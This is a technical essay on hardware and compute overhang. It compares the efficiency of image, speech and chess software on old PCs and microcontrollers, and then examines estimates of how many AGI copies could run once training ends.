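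A graphics processor performs many operations at once, which raises P much more than W. Programs that do little arithmetic on each number they fetch then spend most of their time waiting for data. The Jetson Nano's small graphics processor has a peak speed of 472 billion FLOP a second. ResNet-50 reaches about 60% of that speed and MobileNetV2 about 10%, partly because many of MobileNetV2's filters perform only a few multiplications for each number they read. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 30% when they estimated training compute from training time. If training behaves like inference here, that assumption is about half the correct figure for ResNet-50 and three times the correct figure for MobileNetV2.

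Two models can perform the same number of operations and take very different times to train, depending on how much of the work can run in parallel. An LSTM has to finish one moment of a recording before it can start the next, which leaves much of a graphics processor idle, while a transformer can process many moments together during training. Most of that difference would disappear on a 486, which does one thing at a time.

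Naming the chip may not specify the hardware precisely enough. According to Hailo, its accelerator can process 1,036 images a second with YOLOv8n, a network that locates objects in a picture. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, an add-on board with the same type of accelerator processed 13 images a second. Le and colleagues attribute the gap to work outside the network, since the Raspberry Pi has to prepare each image, remove duplicate detections and pass data back and forth.

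### Libraries and number formats

The library that carries out a network's arithmetic can affect its running time as much as the chip does. On one small processor in Le and colleagues' survey, the same image network takes 336 ms with a tuned library called TinyEngine and 7,821 ms with the standard one, TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers. TinyEngine is 23 times faster with the same network, accuracy and operation count.

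TinyEngine's developers had claimed a much smaller speedup. In *MCUNet*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported that TinyEngine was about 3 times as fast as the standard library and 1.6 times as fast as another. The larger factor may come from running the standard library without the chip designer's routines for speeding it up. A better library should count as an algorithmic gain when the aim is to find out what an old machine could have done, but not when it is to compare network designs.

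Number formats cause a similar problem. Neural networks are usually trained with 32-bit numbers, but most can run with 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the space and so divide B by four. They also raise P on processors with vector instructions, which apply one operation to several short numbers at a time. A 486 has no such instructions, so shorter numbers would save it memory but little or no arithmetic time. The number of operations stays the same, though integer operations are not strictly FLOP.

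Equal cost is the least stable definition, because it also reflects the falling price of hardware. A chip that now costs about $7 can do this kind of arithmetic faster than a desktop computer from the mid-1990s.

### Does a model have to fit in memory?

hippke's post argues that older machines could not run some modern models at all. A 32-bit processor can normally address at most 2^32 bytes, or 4 GB, and hippke concluded that larger models are impossible on such a machine. A commenter replied that they would be slower, not impossible. In a network where each layer needs only the output of the layer before it, the program can load one layer, apply it, discard it and load the next. hippke accepted the point. It matters little for conventional chess engines, whose strength hardly depends on memory, but a lot for neural networks.

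Hardly any 486 had anywhere near 4 GB of memory, so a machine with 16 MB is a more realistic test. Suppose it runs at 70 MIPS, like the 100 MHz 486 on which Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level. A multiply-add takes about five instructions: two to fetch the numbers, one to multiply, one to add and one for the program's bookkeeping, so the machine can perform 14 million multiply-adds a second. Suppose its hard disk delivers 2 MB a second, a plausible speed for the time.

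Lin and colleagues list the storage that ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 need for their parameters, and the peak memory they need for intermediate results. The 8-bit figures for ResNet-50 below are a quarter of the 32-bit ones.

| | ResNet-50, 32 bits | ResNet-50, 8 bits | MobileNetV2, 32 bits | MobileNetV2, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (MB) | 102 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| Intermediate results (MB) | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 1.7 |
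| Reading parameters from disk (s) | 51 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Arithmetic (s) | 286 | 286 | 21 | 21 |

Only the 8-bit MobileNetV2 fits into 16 MB all at once. ResNet-50 still runs if the program loads one layer at a time. Its largest layer has about 2.4 million parameters, or 9.4 MB at 32 bits, and comes near the end of the network, where the intermediate results are small. The intermediate results peak near the beginning, where the layers have few parameters, so the program never has to hold both peaks at once, which would take more than 16 MB.

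The commenter was therefore right about this case, and the disk adds surprisingly little delay. Even if the machine can't read and calculate at the same time, ResNet-50 takes less than six minutes per photograph, and the disk accounts for under a sixth of that. A disk four times slower would still take less time than the arithmetic. The delay is small because a convolutional network applies each filter at many positions in the picture, so it does many calculations with each parameter it reads. ResNet-50 performs about 156 multiply-adds per parameter, and MobileNetV2 about 88.

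The arithmetic times are rough and probably too low. A 486 took several clock cycles to do a multiplication, while MIPS ratings reflect an ordinary mix of instructions with few multiplications. The real times could be several times longer, which would make the disk matter even less.

The commenter thought that old machines could probably even train such networks, slowly. Hernandez and Brown calculate that EfficientNet-b0 needs 6.0 × 10^15 operations to reach AlexNet's accuracy. At 14 million operations a second, that would take nearly 14 years, and training AlexNet itself would take about 600 years. In practice, an old machine would have to run networks trained on a newer one.

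### Trading memory for arithmetic

The intermediate results can be a harder problem than the parameters, because the program has to write them as well as read them. They are the main obstacle on a microcontroller, a single chip with a processor, a little working memory and some permanent flash storage. Microcontrollers run washing machines, thermostats and toys. Most have less than 512 kB of working memory, about a thirtieth of the imagined 486's.

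The first layers need the most memory because they work at nearly the full resolution of the picture. In *MCUNetV2*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that MobileNetV2's third block of layers needs eight times as much memory as the later blocks. They divided the picture into a four-by-four grid of patches, ran the first part of the network on each patch separately, and stored only the small final result for each. With 8-bit numbers, this cut the calculated peak memory from 1,372 kB to 172 kB.

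The saving requires extra arithmetic, because a filter near the edge of one patch also uses pixels from the next. The patches therefore have to overlap, and the program repeats some of its work. For MobileNetV2, this added 10% to the total number of operations. Lin and colleagues reduced that to 3% by moving the wide filters to later layers. Using patches that don't overlap avoids the extra work, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 72.2% to 71.8% and the score for locating objects by 1.5 points.

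Whether a network can run can thus depend on the program as well as the machine. *Split CNN Inference on Networked Microcontrollers* (2026) describes MobileNetV2 as infeasible on a single Teensy 4.1 microcontroller board for lack of memory, and divides the work among several boards. Its images are 112 pixels square, half the usual width, so an 8-bit version should need about a quarter of 1,372 kB, or 343 kB, even without patches. The Teensy has 1 MB of working memory and enough flash storage for the parameters, so the obstacle was probably the number format or the software.

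Better memory management can reduce memory use without extra arithmetic. *MambaLite-Micro* (2025) runs Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, on microcontrollers for tasks that include recognising spoken keywords. It cut peak memory by 83%, to 230 KB, by merging some steps and reusing memory as soon as an intermediate result was no longer needed. Classification accuracy did not change.

### Quantisation, pruning and distillation

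Three techniques make a model smaller after its designers have chosen its basic structure. *Quantisation* stores each parameter with fewer bits. With 8 bits, a program sets 256 evenly spaced levels across the range of values and replaces each parameter with the nearest level. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart, so no parameter changes by more than about 0.004.

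Quantising to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly, as it did for Facebook's speech recogniser. In *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), Banbury, Reddi and colleagues quantised a network that recognises spoken keywords, and its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.6%. The score of a network that detects faulty machines from their sound fell from 0.88 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Going below 8 bits can even improve accuracy when memory is the limit, because it makes room for a larger network. On a microcontroller with 512 kB of memory, Lin and colleagues reached 68.5% on ImageNet with an 8-bit network and 70.7% with a larger 4-bit one. The 4-bit network performs nearly four times as many multiply-adds (474 million instead of 126 million), so someone counting only operations could easily judge it less efficient, even though it is more accurate within the same memory.

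*Pruning* removes parameters that contribute little, usually followed by more training to recover lost accuracy. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of AlexNet's parameters this way without reducing its accuracy. AlexNet had unusually many parameters to spare, and compact networks such as MobileNet tolerate much less pruning. Removing scattered parameters also reduces running time by less than it reduces the parameter count, because the program has to keep track of where the remaining ones belong. Structured pruning avoids this by removing whole filters, which leaves an ordinary smaller network but allows less choice over which parameters to remove.

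In *distillation*, a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. The large network's probabilities carry more information than the correct label alone, such as that a picture of a husky looks a little like a wolf. Distil-Whisper, a distilled version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, has about half the parameters of the original, and its reported word error rates on unfamiliar recordings are within one percentage point of the original's.

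A network with fewer parameters can still need more working memory at its peak. At similar accuracy, MobileNetV2 has 4.6 times fewer parameters than the older ResNet-18, but Lin and colleagues found that its largest intermediate results take up 1.8 times as much memory.

### ImageNet on a microcontroller

Running modern image networks on microcontrollers is the nearest thing in recognition to running Stockfish 8 on a 486. In both cases, new software has to work on a machine far weaker than its designers would normally use. Lin and colleagues' MCUNet project combines TinyEngine with a program that searches for the best network within given limits on memory, storage and time.

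These are results for MCUNet networks on the STM32H743, a microcontroller with 512 kB of working memory and 2 MB of flash storage, as Le and colleagues report them:

| Image width (pixels) | Working memory (KB) | Storage (KB) | Time per image (ms) | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 49 | 842 | 25 | 40.4% |
| 96 | 96 | 727 | 56 | 49.9% |
| 160 | 215 | 830 | 280 | 60.3% |
| 176 | 260 | 835 | 336 | 61.8% |
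| 160 | 416 | 1,825 | 463 | 68.0% |

The first four rows resemble the curve for the slowed Stockfish. Slightly more than doubling the time from 25 ms adds 9.5 points of accuracy, and a further fivefold increase adds about 10. The last row breaks the pattern because its network's parameters take up more than twice as many kilobytes. A microcontroller's storage can therefore limit accuracy even when there is plenty of time.

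Patches raised the record further. Lin and colleagues reached 64.9% with 196 kB of working memory on a chip that costs about $4, and 71.8% with 465 kB on the STM32H743, which costs about $7. The network on the cheaper chip is more accurate than AlexNet, which scored about 63% in 2012, and needs 119 million multiply-adds per image, compared with AlexNet's 770 million. Five years later, the highest microcontroller accuracy in Le and colleagues' benchmark table is 68.2%, still below the 71.8% record.

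The MCUNet experiments also allow a small efficiency comparison on fixed hardware. On a 216 MHz chip required to process five images a second, the best scaled-down MobileNetV2 reached 39.7% accuracy with an older library and 41.6% with TinyEngine. MCUNet reached 40.5% at ten images a second, so it needed about half the time for similar accuracy. Its advantage was slightly less than twofold when both networks used TinyEngine. This is a respectable gain for a network only two years newer, but MobileNetV2 is itself modern. A proper counterpart to the chess experiment would also run a 1990s recognition program on the same chip.

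One smaller machine is the ATmega328P, the 8-bit chip in many Arduino hobby boards, which has 2 KB of working memory, 32 KB of storage and a clock speed of at most 20 MHz. *Deep Microcompression* (2026) combines structured pruning with quantisation to fit networks onto it, and reviews earlier attempts to recognise handwritten digits on it. A 2021 network got 84% of the digits right and took 7.11 seconds for each, while a 2019 network got 99.11% right and took 0.68 seconds for each.

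The older network is far better on both counts, so the differences between programs on this chip come more from how well they fit the task to the machine than from when they were published. The older network shrinks the pictures to 14 pixels square, adds up its products in 16-bit numbers, and keeps everything in the fast working memory. *Deep Microcompression* instead reads parameters from flash storage as it needs them, much as the commenter on hippke's post proposed. This makes room for larger networks but slows them down.

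### Keyword spotting and MLPerf Tiny

The most common speech task on microcontrollers is keyword spotting, or listening for a few fixed words such as "Alexa" or "volume up". It is far easier than transcription because the network only has to choose from a short list. On a standard collection of 35 spoken words, MCUNet reached 91% accuracy at ten classifications a second. It was 2.8 times as fast as the scaled-down networks Lin and colleagues compared it with, and used 4.1 times less working memory.

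MLPerf Tiny, a branch of the MLPerf benchmark, gives such tasks fixed datasets and targets. MLCommons, the industry group that runs it, describes typical devices as running at 10 to 250 MHz on less than 50 milliwatts. Banbury and colleagues set these targets for the recognition tasks:

| Task | Size of reference network (KB) | Its accuracy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords, 12 possible answers | 52.5 | 91.6% | 90% |
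| Is there a person in the picture? | 325 | 86% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ten categories | 96 | 86.5% | 85% |

The targets are slightly lower than the reference scores so that small differences in quantisation don't disqualify an entrant. In the closed division, everyone runs the same network, so the results compare chips and libraries. The open division also allows a different model or retraining, so it is more useful for measuring algorithms, provided the chip stays the same.

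Version 1.3, released in September 2025, added what MLCommons (2025) describes as a one-dimensional network for sequential data such as sound. In the new test, the device has to detect a wake word in a continuous audio stream, with at most eight false alarms and eight misses. Syntiant (2025), a chip maker, says the task uses about 2% of its NDP120 processor's time at 50 MHz, or about a million clock cycles per second of sound. This is the company's own figure, and a chip designed for neural networks does far more per cycle than a 486 could.

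The 486 could probably still have run keyword spotting. The reference network in the table has 38,600 parameters and needs roughly 3 million multiply-adds to classify one second of sound. At 14 million multiply-adds a second, that takes about 0.2 seconds.

### Deadlines

A chess player can wait three minutes for a move, and someone sorting a photograph collection can leave the computer running overnight. But a program for live speech or driving is useless if it is too slow, however accurate it is.

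Live transcription needs a real-time factor below 1. At 1.5, each second of speech adds half a second of delay, so the transcript of a ten-minute talk is complete five minutes after the speaker stops. The 60-million-parameter network in the earlier estimate of training compute performs 1.5 billion multiply-adds per second of speech. The 486 would need 107 seconds to do these, so a ten-minute recording would take about 18 hours.

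Live speech also removes much of the benefit of loading one layer at a time. With a finished recording, the program can load a layer once and apply it to the whole recording before loading the next. A live recogniser has to run every layer again for each new stretch of sound, so a machine with too little memory has to reread the parameters from disk each time. At 8 bits, the parameters take up 60 MB, which the old disk needs 30 seconds to read. Live captions on such a machine would therefore miss their deadline even if the arithmetic took no time.

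A low real-time factor isn't enough either, because the program may have to wait for enough sound before it starts. Software Mansion's *Inference Time*, a guide for phone app developers, notes that Whisper always takes 30 seconds of sound as input, so it pads a short command with silence. The guide recommends a smaller recogniser, Moonshine, for quick responses. On an iPhone 17 Pro, the smallest Moonshine model returns its first piece of text after 0.8 seconds and then produces 19 tokens a second, several times faster than people talk. Moonshine's developers report an average word error rate of about 13% on English test sets, roughly the same as the smallest Whisper model's.

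Small devices usually have tighter limits than that. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) puts the acceptable delay for gesture recognition and keyword spotting at a few to several hundred milliseconds.

hippke's example of an Atari that cannot drive a car is really about a deadline. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres a second. During the 21 seconds that MobileNetV2 needs for one picture on the 486, the car covers almost 600 metres. At ten pictures a second it would cover less than three metres between pictures, but that requires 3 billion multiply-adds a second, over 200 times what the 486 can do. Driving also requires locating objects, and for this a low resolution does more harm than it does for naming them. On the microcontrollers in Le and colleagues' survey, the most accurate object detectors took between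 1.3 and 12.8 seconds per picture.

### A microcontroller is not a 1990s computer

These chips are much faster than a 486 and have much less memory, so they are poor stand-ins for old desktop computers, even though their clock speeds and memories look old-fashioned.

| | 486 in the example | STM32H743 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 100 MHz | up to 480 MHz |
| Working memory | 16 MB | 512 kB |
| Permanent storage | Hard disk, hundreds of MB | 2 MB of flash |
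| Multiply-adds per second | about 14 million | about 240 million |

The last figure comes from the MCUNet network with 60.3% accuracy, which performs 68 million multiply-adds in 280 ms. The modern chip gains more than its clock speed alone would give because it can multiply in a single cycle and handle two pairs of 16-bit numbers at once. With the standard library, the same network takes 6.5 seconds on the same chip, or about 10 million multiply-adds a second. A poor choice of software can therefore make a 2010s microcontroller as slow as the estimate for a 1994 desktop computer.

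Results from microcontrollers therefore overstate the speed of recognition on old desktop computers and understate the size of network they could hold. MCUNet had to use low resolutions and patches because microcontrollers have less memory. A 486 with 16 MB would not need either, but it would be slow. By operation count, it would take 8.5 seconds per photograph to run the network that scored 64.9%, and about 18 seconds to run the one that scored 71.8%.

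Those times are based on an assumed five instructions per multiply-add. Running a network on a working 486 would replace that assumption with a measurement. A reader of hippke's post suggested compiling Stockfish for an old 486, and the same could work for an image network. TinyEngine already turns a network into a self-contained program that needs no operating system, but someone would have to rewrite the routines tuned for modern chips.

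## What diminishing returns and memory limits do to overhang estimates

The size of the overhang at a level of performance P is the algorithmic efficiency gain at that level:

overhang(P) = C_old(P) / C_new(P)

C_old(P) and C_new(P) are the amounts of computation that the old and new methods need to reach performance level P. If C_old(P)/C_new(P) is 100, a machine running the new software performs as well as a machine 100 times faster running the old software.

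The change from AlexNet to EfficientNet-b0 reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of 44 and for running by a factor of 2. Developers can also reduce the computing needed for running by training a smaller model for longer, so a running ratio means little unless the comparison fixes how much training each method gets.

The table gives running-time ratios for three invented methods on machines of different speeds. All three have a ratio of 100 on the fastest machine.

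| Speed of machine (arbitrary units) | Constant gain | Gain that shrinks on small machines | Gain limited by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.2 | 2 |

A measurement on one machine holds for all of them only if the gain is constant. With the shrinking gain, applying a measurement from the fastest machine to the slowest would overestimate the overhang by a factor of 32.

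In the last column, the new method needs 100 times fewer operations on every machine, but its parameters don't fit into the memory of the two slowest. Suppose the old program takes 100 seconds on one of these. The new one would take one second if its parameters were in memory, and it would spend that whole second reading them. Instead, it has to stream them from a disk that is 50 times slower than memory, so it takes 50 seconds. The ratio is therefore 100/50, or 2, rather than the 100 we would get by counting only operations.

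The more often a program uses each parameter it reads, the less a slow disk delays it. ResNet-50 uses each parameter about 156 times per photograph, which is why loading one layer at a time slowed it so little on the imagined 486. A language model that writes one token at a time uses each parameter about once per token, so it would slow down by nearly the full factor of 50.

Working in batches can recover the gain. If the program applies each layer to 50 photographs before loading the next layer, it classifies all 50 in the 50 seconds it takes to read the parameters once, provided the arithmetic is fast enough and the intermediate results fit in memory. The ratio is then 100 again for someone sorting a photograph collection, but the first answer still takes 50 seconds.

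### Three meanings of diminishing returns

People use the phrase "diminishing returns" for at least three different things, and they don't all reduce the overhang.

Often it means that each doubling of hardware adds less performance than the last. This makes the ratio larger. Suppose the new program is d points better than the old one when both have the same computing, and the old one gains s points each time its computing doubles. The old program needs d/s doublings to catch up, so

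overhang = 2^(d/s)

The flatter the old program's curve, the smaller s is and the larger the overhang.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke notes that by August 2020 Stockfish 11 was about 150 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 8 at current speeds. Stockfish 8 gained only 32 points going from half speed to full speed. At that rate, it would need 4.7 more doublings of speed, a factor of 26, to catch up. On a 486, the next doubling adds 124 points and the one after adds 96. If Stockfish 11 kept its 150-point lead on that machine, which hippke did not test, Stockfish 8 would need only 2.4 times the speed to catch up.

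The same effect may explain why hippke's gap narrows on the slowest machines. A constant 300-point lead would equal a factor of about 660 in compute where doubling compute adds 32 points, but only about 2 where doubling adds 309. So the narrowing doesn't show that modern engines lose their lead in playing strength on a 386.

When performance improves slowly with more computing, even a large overhang adds little. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 results, halving the errors would take roughly 150 times the computing, so software with an overhang of 100 would not quite halve them on an existing machine.

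"Diminishing returns" can also mean that further research brings smaller gains. This leaves the measured past overhang unchanged but lowers the forecast. Suppose research brings a tenfold gain in its first decade, and each later decade adds half as many orders of magnitude as the one before. The gain after 20 years is 10^1.5, or about 32. A forecaster who expected the next 20 years to repeat the last 20 would predict another factor of 32, but the gain would be a factor of 2.4. All research after year 20 would add only a factor of 3.2. Linear programming slowed down like this after 2001.

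A third meaning is that better software helps less on weak machines, as in the middle column of the table. An overhang estimate is then too high if it is measured on a modern machine and applied to an old one, and too low in the opposite case.

### hippke's forecast and the objections to it

hippke's forecast for chess relies on the limits of research and of weak machines, not on the flat performance curve. hippke suspects that there is only so much an engine can do on a 486, and guesses that the gap will stay below three orders of magnitude. If the widest gap is now a factor of 100, that leaves room for almost another factor of ten. If it is already close to 1,000, the guess leaves hardly any room at all.

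One reader of hippke's post objected that the results set no upper bound on how well a 486 can play chess. Stockfish 8's performance gives a minimum, but no experiment with existing software can rule out a better program.

The reader's extreme example comes from complexity theory. A program could play perfect chess by checking every line of play, which would take an absurd amount of time but only modest memory. PSPACE is the class of problems a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and P is the class it can solve in a reasonable amount of time. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. If they turned out to be the same, and the conversion added little overhead, a computer built from vacuum tubes might play perfect chess. The lack of a proof doesn't make such a program likely, because most computer scientists expect the classes to differ, and because the classes describe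 how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, which has little bearing on a board of 64 squares.

For binary addition, the reader's example of a problem that never had an overhang, there is a proof that the obvious method can't be improved much. Changing any digit of the input changes the answer, so a circuit needs at least one logic gate per digit, and the obvious method uses only a few per digit.

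The same reasoning gives a much weaker limit for image recognition. A photograph 224 pixels square consists of about 150,000 numbers, so a program that uses all of them needs at least about that many operations. EfficientNet-b0 performs 390 million, so the limit allows a further reduction of about 2,600 times, though nobody knows how much of that is achievable.

The reader also suggests that expert work in programming or engineering should take about as much computing as expert chess, because the human brain didn't evolve for any of them. This argument doesn't extend to image and speech recognition, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and hearing. Matching people at these may therefore take far more computing than matching them at chess.

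The overhang ratio can be enormous even where hippke expects a cap, as with running a self-driving car on an Atari. A method might cut the computing needed for driving by a factor of a million and still require more than the Atari can provide.

hippke's other concern is that future software may depend on new kinds of hardware, such as graphics processors with large memories. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, needed such hardware, most older machines would be unusable for it. The overhang would then stay small until manufacturers had built enough new machines.

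Something like this may be happening with language models. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, most of the hardware now available for running models can't efficiently serve those with tens of trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 125 Nvidia H100s, widely used AI chips with 80 GB each. Google's newest chips can already handle such models, but the paper forecasts that Nvidia will not build enough of a suitable system until late 2028 or 2029.

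Older chips still appear to be useful, even if they are a poor choice for the very largest models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling but have recently soared, because there is enough demand to keep both old and new chips in use.

### Many copies of one model

Some people expect a large overhang for a different reason, which is that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. The chips that trained the model can then run a great many copies. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, uses the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second, and devrandom assumes that each copy needs 40:

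2,000 / 40 × 24,000 = 1.2 million copies

devrandom assumes that these ratios will also hold for AGI. If so, about a million copies could start work as soon as training ended, and devrandom thinks that together they would probably amount to a superintelligence.

A more general formula shows what determines the number of copies. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running takes about two. If training on D tokens takes T seconds, and each copy processes s tokens a second, the same chips can run

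copies = 3D / (T × s)

This assumes the chips are equally efficient at training and running the model. A reader of devrandom's post pointed out that a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute both to train and to run, so the number of parameters cancels out.

*Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, describes one by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calculated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. His assumptions imply about 10 trillion training tokens, 115 days of training and 10 tokens a second per copy, and with these values the formula also gives 300,000. Davidson also assumed that each later generation would train on ten times as much data, so his estimate rises to 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. That growth comes entirely from the additional training data and the bigger clusters needed to process it.

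The formula does not compare an old algorithm with a new one. In image recognition, training AlexNet took as much computing as using it to classify 346 million photographs, while training EfficientNet-b0 to the same accuracy took only as much as using it to classify 15 million. The training-to-running ratio therefore fell by a factor of 22, while training algorithms became 44 times more efficient. By contrast, Stockfish 8 has a large lead over older engines and almost no training compute. devrandom acknowledges the difference and describes hippke's post as about "a slightly different dynamic".

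Using "overhang" for different ideas encourages confusion. According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, people have used it to mean that inference takes little compute, though this usage has become less common. *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time. If the term must have one meaning, the post prefers yet another, that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

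Better algorithms can increase or reduce the number of copies, depending on what they make more efficient. As *Counting AGIs* explains, more efficient training brings AGI sooner, while running AGI more efficiently increases the number of copies. A method that improved only training could reduce the initial number, because a developer could reach AGI with a smaller cluster, which would run fewer copies.

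Some forecasts combine both arguments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, with 6% of its computing power. It assumes significant progress in algorithmic efficiency first, so only part of the result comes from copying.

At the other extreme, *Foom & Doom 1* discusses the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team builds a superintelligence with very little compute. This argument relies only on better algorithms. It requires C_new to be tiny and would work even if there were only one copy.

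### Memory, thinking time and busy chips

The most detailed criticism of devrandom's estimate, in the comments on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, is that memory limits the number of copies before arithmetic does. Copies can share one set of parameters, but each needs its own working memory, known as the KV cache, for the text it is processing.

devrandom's estimate requires each H100 to run 50 copies. Suppose eight H100s, with 640 GB of memory in total, share one set of 8-bit parameters. The parameters take up 70 GB, which leaves about 1.4 GB for each of 400 copies, or enough for roughly 4,000 tokens. That is plenty for a short question but far too little for a long research project.

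Larger models could make the problem much worse. The commenter imagines an AGI with 100 trillion parameters whose cache is only 1% as large as the parameters. A million copies would then need about 10 million chips. At one byte per parameter, devrandom's 24,000 chips would hold fewer than 2,000 copies.

Long caches also waste arithmetic capacity. An H100 can perform up to about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, so it is efficient only when many copies of the model use each parameter it fetches. Classifying 50 photographs at once is efficient for the same reason. Copies can't share fetched cache data this way, because each copy has a different cache.

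Another reader replied that, judging by what companies charge, producing a token costs only 3 to 10 times as much as reading one. The critic answered that these prices reflect today's mix of requests, many of which need little cache. Both can be right, but AGI copies would presumably work on long tasks, where the memory objection is strongest. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* also notes that memory bandwidth typically limits how fast a model can produce text when it has a lot of earlier text to keep track of.

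The number of copies falls further if a model needs a lot of inference compute for each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calculates that a model using 100 times as much per task can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the first human-level systems would be more expensive to run.

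Extra thinking time also complicates the overhang ratio. As a rule of thumb, Forethought treats a tenfold increase in inference compute as worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. By that rule, a model using 100 times more inference compute could reach the same P with 25 times less training compute. If we compared only training compute, we would mistake this for a 25-fold algorithmic gain.

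Epoch AI based its own estimate on the chips OpenAI uses to run models, not on a training cluster. It estimates that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Each one represents a human's daily output on tasks that current models can do. Like devrandom's figure, this measures the amount of work, not its quality. One commenter on devrandom's post asked whether 100,000 copies of GPT-4 working together would be as intelligent as a much later model, and thought the answer so far seemed to be no. Similarly, a million copies of an image classifier can label a million photographs at once, but no more accurately than one copy would.

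A reader of *Counting AGIs* argued that the estimate should include most of the world's computing, because a company with AGI could outbid other customers for it, or the model could leak. That would raise the estimate considerably, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. But much of this hardware is already in use. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives reasons to expect developers to use about as much computing to run models as to train them, and Second Thoughts reports that demand has been growing faster than supply.

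New copies would therefore mostly displace other work instead of filling idle machines. Better algorithms, however, can free capacity on machines that are already busy. If a new recogniser does the same job with a tenth of the operations, and memory isn't the limit, it frees nine-tenths of a computer that was fully occupied by the old one.
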